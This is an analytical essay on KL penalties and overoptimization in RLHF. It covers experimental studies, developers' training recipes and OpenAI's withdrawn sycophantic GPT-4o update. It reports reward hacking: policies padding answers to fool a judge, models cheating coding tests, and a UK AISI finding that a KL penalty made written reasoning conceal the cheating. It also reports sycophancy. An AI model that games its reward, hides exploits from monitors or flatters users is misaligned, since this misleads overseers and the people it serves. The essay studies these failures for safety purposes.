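Starting each new round from the last policy worked much worse than restarting from the original model. The policy was already far from the original model before any new training. Long optimization had also made its responses less varied, which left reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from. After these policies overoptimized again in the second round, their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model, with the same way of sampling preference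 data, improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. These policies improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimized seeds did not recover. The method did not fully match restarting, although the difference was smaller with larger proxies.

These results cast doubt on the prediction for iterated RLHF, which is based on the assumption that each round starts over on the same curve. A policy that has already overoptimized may not start over, even with a new reward model. A fairer test would stop each round before the curve peaks.

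Most of the improvement came by the third round, and every design still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can agree while the extremes differ. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, most rapidly in the first.

Within one round, the study meets the same conditions as Gao and colleagues' experiment, and its judge has the same weakness. The reward model changes between rounds by design, so if a fourth-round policy scores better at 150 nats than a first-round policy, that is evidence that the new reward model is better, not that 150 nats is safe.

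### When a KL penalty helps

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in February 2026, compares training with and without a KL penalty on several kinds of reward. It also tests gradient regularization as an alternative to the penalty. The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's weights change, and the method subtracts a multiple of its squared length from the objective. This steers training toward flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. The rationale is that a narrow peak in a proxy reward is often an error, because if two nearly equivalent responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. The method would not help with an error that is broad and flat.

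In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 models learned to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the preference data and also judged the final responses against reference answers.

| Win rate | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
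| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers used early stopping in every run, and the KL penalty still added between 4 and 9 points. If the penalty did nothing more than early stopping, as in the 2022 experiment, the second and third rows should be about equal.

The difference in algorithms may explain part of this disagreement. These runs used a simple policy-gradient method without PPO's limit on each update, so an explicit penalty could help more. Tuning may also explain part of it, because each KL result is the best of two to five coefficients, while a run without a penalty has no coefficient to tune.

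Chance also matters at this scale. The researchers repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline twice, with new starting policies and reward models. The three KL-penalty runs had win rates of 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent, a much wider spread than the gap between methods. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, while reference resets beat the KL penalty only once.

Another experiment used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems whose final answers a program can check. The researchers trained the same models with two rewards. One was a set of rules that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the rule for correctness with a score from a small language model, which was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

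| Training method | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the language model as judge and no KL penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Unregularized policies filled their answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's score. A KL penalty prevented the collapse. With the rule-based reward, the same coefficient reduced the smaller model's performance by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The same β can therefore prevent collapse under one reward but only limit learning under another.

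*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers an explanation based on experiments with automatically graded tasks. The grader accepts both real solutions and hacks, and a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the base model's mix of the two. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one setting, training had reduced the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, averaged over ten seeds.

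The gradient regularization paper also tests whether resetting the reference is equivalent in practice to lowering β, as the algebra for exact rounds predicts. It compares two runs of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia summarizer, one with β = 0.3 and regular resets, the other with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. After about 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets.

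Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference worked better than any fixed β, but not as well as the resets. The researchers attribute the resets' advantage to the gradient shrinking late in each interval between them, which leaves the policy in a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. With resets, this summarizer's win rate, as judged by the gold model, rose from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it barely changed, from 82.5 to 82.0 percent.

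The summarization sweep meets the first four conditions, since the paper plots the gold score against the measured KL from the initial model for a range of coefficients. The two tables above give no distances, so they provide evidence about the penalty but little evidence about a budget. The math experiment has the most independent outcome measure in this section, because a response succeeds only if it matches a known correct answer.

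### A penalty that hides the exploit

A penalty can also change where an exploit is visible. In June 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute posted preliminary results on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained two open 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5, on coding problems that the models solved less than 2 percent of the time. The system prompt described three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem and told the model not to use them. The reward depended on passing the tests, plus a small check on the format of the reasoning.

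The models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty of β = 0.02. In all three Olmo seeds, however, their written reasoning omitted the cheating more often with the penalty. In the single Qwen comparison, the reasoning failed to match the behavior about 70 percent of the time without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

The researchers currently hypothesize that the penalty acts on every token, while the reward for passing the tests depends only on the final code. If a model can carry out a simple exploit without reasoning about it, describing the exploit earns no extra reward. The penalty would then pull the reasoning back toward the reference model's style, which looks like an honest attempt at the problem. Applying the penalty only to the final code cut the mismatch by about half, and penalizing unfaithful reasoning directly nearly eliminated it.

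The KL on the reasoning tokens was much smaller in the runs with unfaithful reasoning than in the runs where the researchers rewarded faithfulness. Cheating was harder to detect when this KL was low. Someone who averaged KL over the whole response could therefore mistake concealment for good behavior.

This study has a known reference, a fixed reward and an outcome that doesn't depend on the reward alone. It compares one KL coefficient with no KL penalty, so it can't locate a threshold. The same three exploits worked on every problem, which may have made them easy to memorize, and the Qwen result comes from one seed. UK AISI's researchers are unsure how relevant the study is to production, partly because they don't know which developers use a KL penalty.

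### Do small experiments resemble production?

The main objection to this evidence is that production training may work differently. The policies whose quality researchers measured at many KL distances had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote fairly short answers. Most were trained against one reward model at a time, with a larger "gold" model in place of human raters. A developer's raters are less consistent than a gold model that always picks the response with the higher score, and they make mistakes that a gold model can't represent.

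It is unclear whether these experiments overstate or understate overoptimization. Larger reward models delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and larger policies were less prone to it in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so small models may exaggerate the problem. But a proxy and a gold model built in similar ways may share errors, and exploiting a shared error looks like real improvement. Gao and colleagues also expected that more capable models might one day manipulate their reward deliberately. Their experiments could not capture this, and they advised caution in extrapolating from the results.

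Only controlled experiments vary the KL budget while holding the rest of the pipeline fixed. A developer could make the same comparison with a full-sized model, but would have to train or save versions at many distances from the initial model and have someone judge each one. Small experiments can also refute general claims. A single run in which a penalty prevents a collapse disproves the claim that penalties never help. If the model still learns to exploit the reward in even one penalized run, then having a penalty is not always enough.

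The objection applies more to some results than others. Quality rose and then fell with PPO, best-of-n, and DPO and its relatives, on several families of models, and with both gold reward models and GPT-4 as judge. I would be surprised if production models were exempt, although a good enough reward model might push the decline beyond any KL distance that a developer would use. I'd also expect better reward models and new comparisons to help in production, since both address the error itself. Concealed cheating could plausibly occur in larger models too, because it requires only a penalty on the reasoning and an exploit simple enough to carry out without that reasoning. How often that combination occurs in production is unknown.

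A KL distance that is safe in one setup may not be safe in another. Best-of-n could pass its peak within 10 nats, while reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxy took far more KL to do comparable damage. The collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw at about 200 nats came from responses of at most 256 tokens, so it occurred at no less than 0.8 nats per token. With the next round's reward model, the outcome at that distance was already different. A developer who wants a limit for a new assistant would have to measure the curve again with that assistant's reward model, reference and prompts.

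## What developers' published recipes reveal about KL

A finished assistant can support a claim about a KL budget only if its developer publishes enough to meet the five conditions set out earlier. Several developers have described their training in detail, but they report many settings and very few KL distances. The settings are also harder to compare than they look.

### Two recipes with a coefficient of 0.001

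Anthropic's first detailed account of training an assistant was *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022). They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with PPO and subtracted 0.001 times the KL divergence from the reward. The divergence was typically under 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. They used the reward model's raw Bradley–Terry scores, and on that scale a response that scores 0.1 points higher is predicted to win 52.5 percent of comparisons. They expected the penalty to have very little effect for most of training and thought it might be "wholly unnecessary".

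The length of Anthropic's runs, the learning rate and PPO's limit on each update must have done much more than the KL coefficient to keep the divergence under 100 nats. At the exact optimum for β = 0.001, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of e^1000 in relative probability, so a fully trained policy would give the top-scoring response practically every time. Anthropic's runs ended long before reaching that optimum.

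The figure's one advantage is that it measures the full KL from the original reference, so there are no separate rounds to add up. Anthropic collected new comparisons roughly every week, but trained a new policy each time instead of continuing from the last one. The final runs started from a model that had been trained to imitate its own behavior when given a long prompt (a step called context distillation) and had no preference training.

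A single KL distance can be too large for some prompts and too small for others. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy's reward scores lay in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while on ordinary requests they lay well inside the range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and probably under-optimized helpfulness in the same policy.

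They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, without appealing to the KL coefficient. They also blamed their data collection. Raters in the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the model learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful refusal looks like.

The paper also includes an experiment that comes close to properly testing a KL budget. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second throughout training. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimization. Over much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the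 KL from the starting policy.

The policies in this experiment ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, so the largest was far bigger than the policies in the later gold-model experiments. The experiment's judge is weak because both reward models learned from the same pool of raters, so an error the raters share would appear in both. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for a similar reason. They also had raters compare snapshots of the assistant directly, and found that it improved, but not in the way the reward model's scores predicted.

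DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, uses the same coefficient. *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an Interconnects podcast episode hosted by Lambert, describes how DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. R1 went through a short supervised stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second supervised stage on selected responses, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

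DeepSeek reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001, replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each of the 26 intervals had reached its exact optimum on the same reward, the final policy would match the optimum of a single run that kept the original reference and used a coefficient of about 0.00004.

Even without the replacements, R1's KL coefficient of 0.001 would not have the same effect as Anthropic's 0.001. Anthropic subtracted the KL penalty from a raw reward. DeepSeek used GRPO, which rescales the reward but not the penalty, and the penalty's pull toward the reference model levels off. For a response that training has made more likely, that pull can't exceed 0.001, while a reward one standard deviation above the group's average pushes the other way with a strength of 1.

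R1's second supervised stage trains on responses that the first round of reinforcement learning helped to produce, so the resulting model takes on some of that round's behavior. If this model then becomes the reference for the final round, the logged KL starts again from zero. The "supervised fine-tuned model" in a recent recipe may therefore already reflect a good deal of reward optimization, whereas in 2022 the term usually meant a model that had imitated people.

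### Rounds, selection and filters

Meta used much larger coefficients for Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a β of 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Meta first rescaled the reward to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so at β = 0.01 a policy 100 nats from its reference loses one standard deviation of reward. At β = 0.005, a policy loses the same amount at 200 nats.

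The reward was the safety model's score if the prompt carried a safety tag or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. Changing either model or the threshold would alter what a given β allowed on some prompts but not others.

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning on best-of-n responses, so there was no PPO and no KL penalty. After that, it ran PPO starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. The Llama 2 paper identifies the reference in the penalty only as the "original policy". If that means the model at the start of PPO, the penalty did not measure how far rejection sampling had already moved the model.

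The best-of-n formula would limit part of that movement. Meta plotted the reward for up to 100 samples per prompt, and for 100 samples the formula gives 3.6 nats. But the formula measures distance from the distribution that produced the samples, and Meta also changed that distribution by adjusting the sampling temperature. For a model that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature with 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely, so the candidates came from a flatter distribution than the model's own.

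The formula gives no upper bound on KL for the smaller models. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the others on its selected responses. When a 7-billion-parameter model imitates those responses, its KL from its starting point depends little on how many samples the larger model drew.

Meta also selected among several candidate models at each round. It compared them first by their scores under the latest reward models and left human evaluation for the major versions. Picking the best of several policies by reward is best-of-n applied to whole training runs, and it adds optimization against the reward model that no KL term measures.

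Touvron and colleagues found the KL penalty useful for keeping training stable and reducing reward hacking, but they report no comparison with a run that lacked it. They also stopped PPO after 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts to decide when. To check their own reward models, they scored responses with a more general one trained on public preference data. They saw no sign that their rewards had diverged from human preferences, and guessed that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent this.

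An experiment at Anthropic gives that guess some support. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings on equal amounts of comparison data. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models, while about a third of the second's came from policies trained in later rounds and another third from rejection sampling. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. Since the KL coefficient was the same in both runs, the improvement came from the data. The experiment doesn't isolate exploitation, but it shows that newer comparisons can improve an assistant without a stronger KL penalty.

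The third version of Llama 2-Chat learned only from samples from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues then added the best samples from all earlier versions. They also mention that each new version started from the base model. More rounds of training therefore meant more and better data, but not necessarily a longer chain of weight updates.

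Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3 in 2024. Interconnects describes six rounds of training, each consisting of a new reward model, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Meta drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt, which limits the KL divergence of the selected responses from the distribution that produced them to at most 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 2.4 nats for 30. The DPO stage used β = 0.1, which sets no limit on the divergence, so a limit can be calculated only for the selection of training examples.

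Meta used other safeguards alongside DPO when training Llama 3. It added a loss term that rewards the preferred response's absolute likelihood, averaged the weights of models from different training runs, and removed training examples with excessive apologies or exclamation marks. If Llama 3 apologizes less than an earlier assistant, the data filter is a simpler explanation than a well-chosen β, but nothing in the recipe lets us separate their effects.

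### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

By 2026 several developers of open models had removed the KL penalty from the stage that teaches reasoning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives faster improvement as the reason. That model's reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. Each answer receives a reward of one or zero from a judge model or an automatic evaluation system chosen for that type of problem.

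The GLM-5 loss still contains a β, set to 2, but it limits the mismatch in token probabilities between two programs. One generates the model's responses and the other computes the updates, and small numerical differences can make them assign different probabilities to the same token. If the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2, training ignores that token. This β does not involve a reference model, whereas a KL coefficient of 2 would very strongly penalize divergence from one.

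*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time. According to Lambert, the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Without a reference policy, the training loop has no second model against which to log how far the policy has moved.

*Tmax* (2026) is the most informative of these cases because its developers tried a KL penalty before rejecting it. It presents a recipe for training command-line agents with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using a reward that depends only on whether the task succeeded. The 9-billion-parameter agent solves 33 percent of the command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses no penalty (β = 0).

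The collapses in the TMax trial were failures of training stability, not cases of agents exploiting their reward. They became more common in tasks with more than ten turns and didn't occur in tasks with fewer than five. The trial is evidence that a KL penalty can reduce performance and make training somewhat more stable, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would have stopped an agent from exploiting its reward.

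Lambert explains the trend by saying that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. If the reward can be trusted, movement away from the reference is mostly progress. I think this explains why developers are comfortable without the KL penalty, but rewards from automatic checks can still be exploited. The UK AI Security Institute's models learned to pass coding tests by cheating, with and without a penalty. A judge model that marks science answers right or wrong can also be overoptimized, because it is still a model even if it returns only a one or a zero.

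Recent recipes have replaced the KL penalty with limits on how far the model being trained may drift from the model that generated the trajectory. In long agent tasks, the generating model may be several updates older, which adds to the numerical mismatch between the two. GLM-5's recipe, for instance, stops raising a token's probability once an update has made it 1.28 times as likely. Because each limit is measured against a recent version of the policy, ten successive updates at that limit would make the token about twelve times as likely. Such limits keep individual steps small but, like a reference that moves every round, don't bound how far the policy can move in total.

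Yet a model trained without the penalty can stay close to the original. Lambert points to *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original in KL. Supervised training on outside examples moved models further for the same performance. Reinforcement learning stayed closer because it trains on the model's own samples, and this effect doesn't need a penalty. In those experiments, the KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its other abilities the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96.

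The divergence in that finding runs in the opposite direction from a KL penalty, averaging over the original model's responses rather than the new policy's. The two directions agree for small changes but can differ greatly for large ones, so an R² of 0.96 doesn't justify estimating forgetting from an ordinary KL log. Keeping old abilities also doesn't guarantee honest behavior, since a model could retain all its knowledge of chemistry and still flatter its users.

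KL values from chat training are also hard to apply to agent training, because an agent's trajectory can run to tens of thousands of tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL from the reference model adds up to 500 nats over a 50,000-token trajectory. That is five times what Anthropic reported for its assistant, even though the model's next-token distributions have barely changed.

Defaults in training software are no more reliable as evidence than old figures. Lambert notes that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, now has a fixed β of 0.05, although the OLMo run with β set to zero came from the same project.

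### Learned rewards in recent recipes

Sycophancy and padding come mainly from rewards that stand in for human preferences, and it is less clear whether recent pipelines use a KL penalty with those rewards. GLM-5 has a separate stage of general reinforcement learning for conversation, after the reasoning and agent stages. Its goals include correctness, quality on particular tasks, and "emotional intelligence", which covers empathy and a natural style. GLM-5 removes the KL penalty from the reasoning stage, but its description of the general stage doesn't mention KL, so we can't tell whether the penalty is used there.

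The description does say that Z.ai tried to limit exploitation by combining fixed rules, conventional reward models that output a score, and language models that write an evaluation. The conventional models gave steadier results than the written evaluations but were easier to exploit through superficial patterns. Z.ai also included responses written by human experts, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

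These measures directly affect length and style. To tell whether GLM-5's KL budget had kept its answers short, one would first have to subtract the effects of the human examples and of the earlier supervised stage, which was already meant to make the style more concise than the previous model's.

To limit reward hacking in R1, DeepSeek relied mostly on a form of early stopping, training only briefly on rewards from preference models. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them led to reward hacking despite a KL coefficient of 0.001.

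DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026. On tasks without a checkable answer, the model grades responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with only a small amount of human labeling. Because the policy is also the grader, the reward changes whenever the policy does. A sweep over KL coefficients would produce a different grader at every setting, so nobody could attribute a difference in behavior to KL distance alone.

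### A KL term that points at teachers

DeepSeek-V4's last stage has a KL divergence as its entire objective, yet that divergence restrains nothing in the usual sense. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then trained one general model, the student, to match the specialists on the student's own responses:

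minimize w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + … + w_N · KL(π ‖ π_N)

Here π is the student, π₁ to π_N are the specialist teachers, and the weights w reflect each teacher's importance. The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means the student writes the responses. For every token, the teacher supplies its own probabilities, and training moves the student toward them. On a mathematics problem, the student learns mainly from the mathematics teacher.

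Distillation has no separate reward, so the training signal comes entirely from the KL term, which pulls the student toward teacher models that reinforcement learning has already moved away from the original reference. A student that matches its teacher perfectly has a KL of zero from the teacher but is as far from the original reference as the teacher is.

Suppose the original reference model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time, and a conversation specialist agrees 83 percent of the time after its own reinforcement learning. A student that copies the specialist exactly will show a KL of zero in the distillation log, but its KL from the original reference on those prompts will be about 0.9 nats. The falling curve in the log would look like growing restraint, even though the student is learning to agree with false beliefs more often.

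With several teachers on the same prompt, the student settles between them. If the weights add up to one, the exact solution is a weighted geometric average:

π ∝ π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · π_N^w_N

If the teacher that agrees 83 percent of the time and one that has stayed at 20 percent are given equal weight, the student agrees 53 percent of the time. This puts the student about 0.25 nats from each teacher and 0.26 from the original. A second teacher that has not moved therefore limits how far the student moves from the original, much as a reference model would. The strength of this effect depends on the weights and on which teachers are used for which prompts.

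GLM-5 ends with a related stage that contains some of this braking. Training for reasoning, then agent tasks, then conversation had gradually worn away earlier skills. Z.ai therefore used the final models from earlier stages as teachers, on prompts from their own training. In place of a reward, each token gets the score

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 40 percent and the teacher 10 percent, the score is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Averaged over the student's own tokens, this score is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so raising it reduces the divergence. GLM-5's recipe removed the KL penalty for reasoning, but its last stage pulls the model toward earlier versions of itself, so it would be wrong to describe the whole recipe as training "without KL."

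Distillation from specialists has spread quickly. Interconnects traces it to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026 and also describes it in DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which goes through two cycles with refreshed teachers. Diogenes writes in the study notes *Kimi K3* that Moonshot trained nine experts for different domains and levels of reasoning effort and combined them the same way. Kimi K3 may therefore have no reference policy and still have been trained, at the end, to minimize a KL divergence.

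Developers train specialists separately because reinforcement learning on many subjects at once tends to strengthen some abilities and weaken others, and because separate teams can work in parallel. Anyone trying to reconstruct a KL budget must therefore account for several branches of training. Each specialist has its own starting point, rewards and length of run, and the final model's distance from the original reference depends on all of them.

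### The record for closed models

Many arguments about deployed assistants concern closed models, for which open recipes are only a rough guide. Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, base their account of current practice largely on reports from open-weight developers. Lambert guesses that some human preference data is probably still in use, that synthetic data plays a much larger part, and that learned reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

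Older publications from closed developers don't settle the question either. Anthropic's 2022 paper describes a 52-billion-parameter research assistant that predates every model the company now sells. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the same year, combined a KL penalty with continued training on ordinary text to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. According to Lambert, developers use most additions of this kind to stabilize one setup, then drop them in the next generation of models.

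When a developer does not publish its KL coefficient, outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a strong penalty, a weak one or none. Critics who conclude that the developer trains without restraint are guessing, as are defenders who assume it uses the textbook penalty.

More detail would help only up to a point. Lambert says that companies and nonprofits ask for advice on their post-training, but it is hard to give any without spending twenty hours a week on the details of the recipe. In Lambert's view, even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study. An outsider trying to infer a KL distance from a few published settings is in a much weaker position than an invited adviser.

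### How many recipes could serve as a test

The table compares the eight recipes. Its distance entries cover only the training stages and accounts described above, and the penalty entries for Kimi K3 and TMax come from Lambert's summary.

| Recipe | KL coefficient and reference | KL reached | Rounds or stages | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 0.001, from the initial policy | Typically under 100 nats | Roughly weekly, with a new policy each time | New comparisons, adjusted mix of prompts |
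| Llama 2 | 0.01 or 0.005, from the "original policy" | None given | Five versions | Rejection sampling, early stopping, separate safety reward |
| Llama 3 | No explicit penalty; DPO with β = 0.1 | None given | Six rounds | Likelihood term, model averaging, filters on tone |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001; in R1-Zero, a new reference every 400 steps | None given with these settings | Two RL stages, each after a supervised stage | Brief use of preference rewards |
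| GLM-5 | None for reasoning; unspecified for conversation | None given for these stages | Three RL stages, then distillation | Mixed rewards, human-written examples |
| Kimi K3 | No penalty and no reference | None in Lambert's summary | Nine specialists, then distillation | Limit on drift from the sampling policy |
| TMax | 0, after a trial of a small penalty | None in Lambert's summary | RL on task outcomes | Adjustments for stability |
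| DeepSeek-V4 | Final stage pulls toward teachers | None given for distillation | More than ten specialists, then distillation | Rubrics, jointly trained grader |

On this evidence, none of the eight recipes meets all five conditions for a test. Anthropic's comes closest because of its split-data experiment, which has a known starting point, a measured KL, a fixed reward and snapshots at many distances from that starting point. The experiment falls short mainly because its two reward models learned from the same raters. It also tests policies trained for research, whereas the assistant Anthropic finally preferred came out of several rounds with changing reward models.

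The condition that recipes most often fail to meet is reporting a measured KL. Only Anthropic's gives a figure, "typically under 100", which loosely describes many runs. Recipes vary the KL budget almost as rarely. The only examples are Anthropic's snapshots and the trial of a small penalty in TMax, where the known outcomes are stability and reward.

Developers of preference-trained assistants also tend to deliberately change the reward, replacing the reward model as new comparisons correct its mistakes. The more consistently they do this, the less we can learn about the effect of KL distance by comparing their successive models. Outcomes judged independently of the reward model are easier to find. For Llama 2-Chat, three people rated each comparison on about 4,000 prompts, and the largest model beat ChatGPT on 36 percent of them and tied on 31.5 percent. Without a corresponding KL distance,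 these ratings are evidence about the assistant but not about its KL budget.

The missing number would be the easiest of the five to supply. A developer who kept an early checkpoint's weights can use samples to estimate the distance between that checkpoint and the later model, with no new training. The developer could then publish the estimate, along with a description of the prompts and the checkpoint, without releasing either model.

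## What the behavior of deployed assistants can and cannot show

Published recipes rarely include a KL distance, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the finished assistant's behavior. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, it starts with a pretrained model, applies supervised fine-tuning, and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written guidelines for model behavior, and whether users like the response. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in a single model.

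The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

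The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the model it released. Engineers created many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on users, who preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, but OpenAI released it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

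| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, called GG |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI rolls out HH to all users |
| April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts a rollback to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

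Neither of OpenAI's two public explanations mentions KL. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Employees similarly told the Times that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

### What the episode says about rewards

The episode is good evidence that the mix of rewards matters, as the covariance theorem predicts. It is weaker evidence about any single reward, because OpenAI hedged its diagnosis and published no comparison that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

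The rollback can't serve as that comparison, because HH and GG differed in several ways. GG was also sycophantic, so the signal introduced in April can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI still went back to GG because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

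For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the reward in the opposite direction by grading responses for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of conversations, the main model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. These results fit the reward explanation, but GPT-5 was a new model with many other changes. The card also doesn't establish that the grader used for evaluation was independent of the one used in training.

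A controlled experiment isolates the reward better than observing deployed assistants does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a language model judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with a grading rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

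After 1,000 steps, the model trained to emphasize the value was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs. On average, these models wrongly agreed with the user 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for their counterparts. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. Longer optimization thus amplified the difference between the rubrics' effects, but the number of steps does not measure KL distance. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing the value increased sycophancy in some pairs and reduced it in others.

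### Would a tighter budget have prevented it?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reference model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time. The primary reward subtracts 1 point for agreeing, and a new feedback signal adds 1.5 points, for a net bonus of 0.5 points. The table gives the agreement rate after exact optimization.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8% | 15% |
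| Primary signal plus feedback | 29% | 23% |

With the feedback signal, tripling β lowers agreement from 29 to 23 percent. No KL penalty, however strong, could lower it below the reference model's 20 percent, though the old reward had lowered it to 8 percent at β = 1. Under the old reward, tripling β would have made the assistant more sycophantic by limiting how much that reward reduced agreement.

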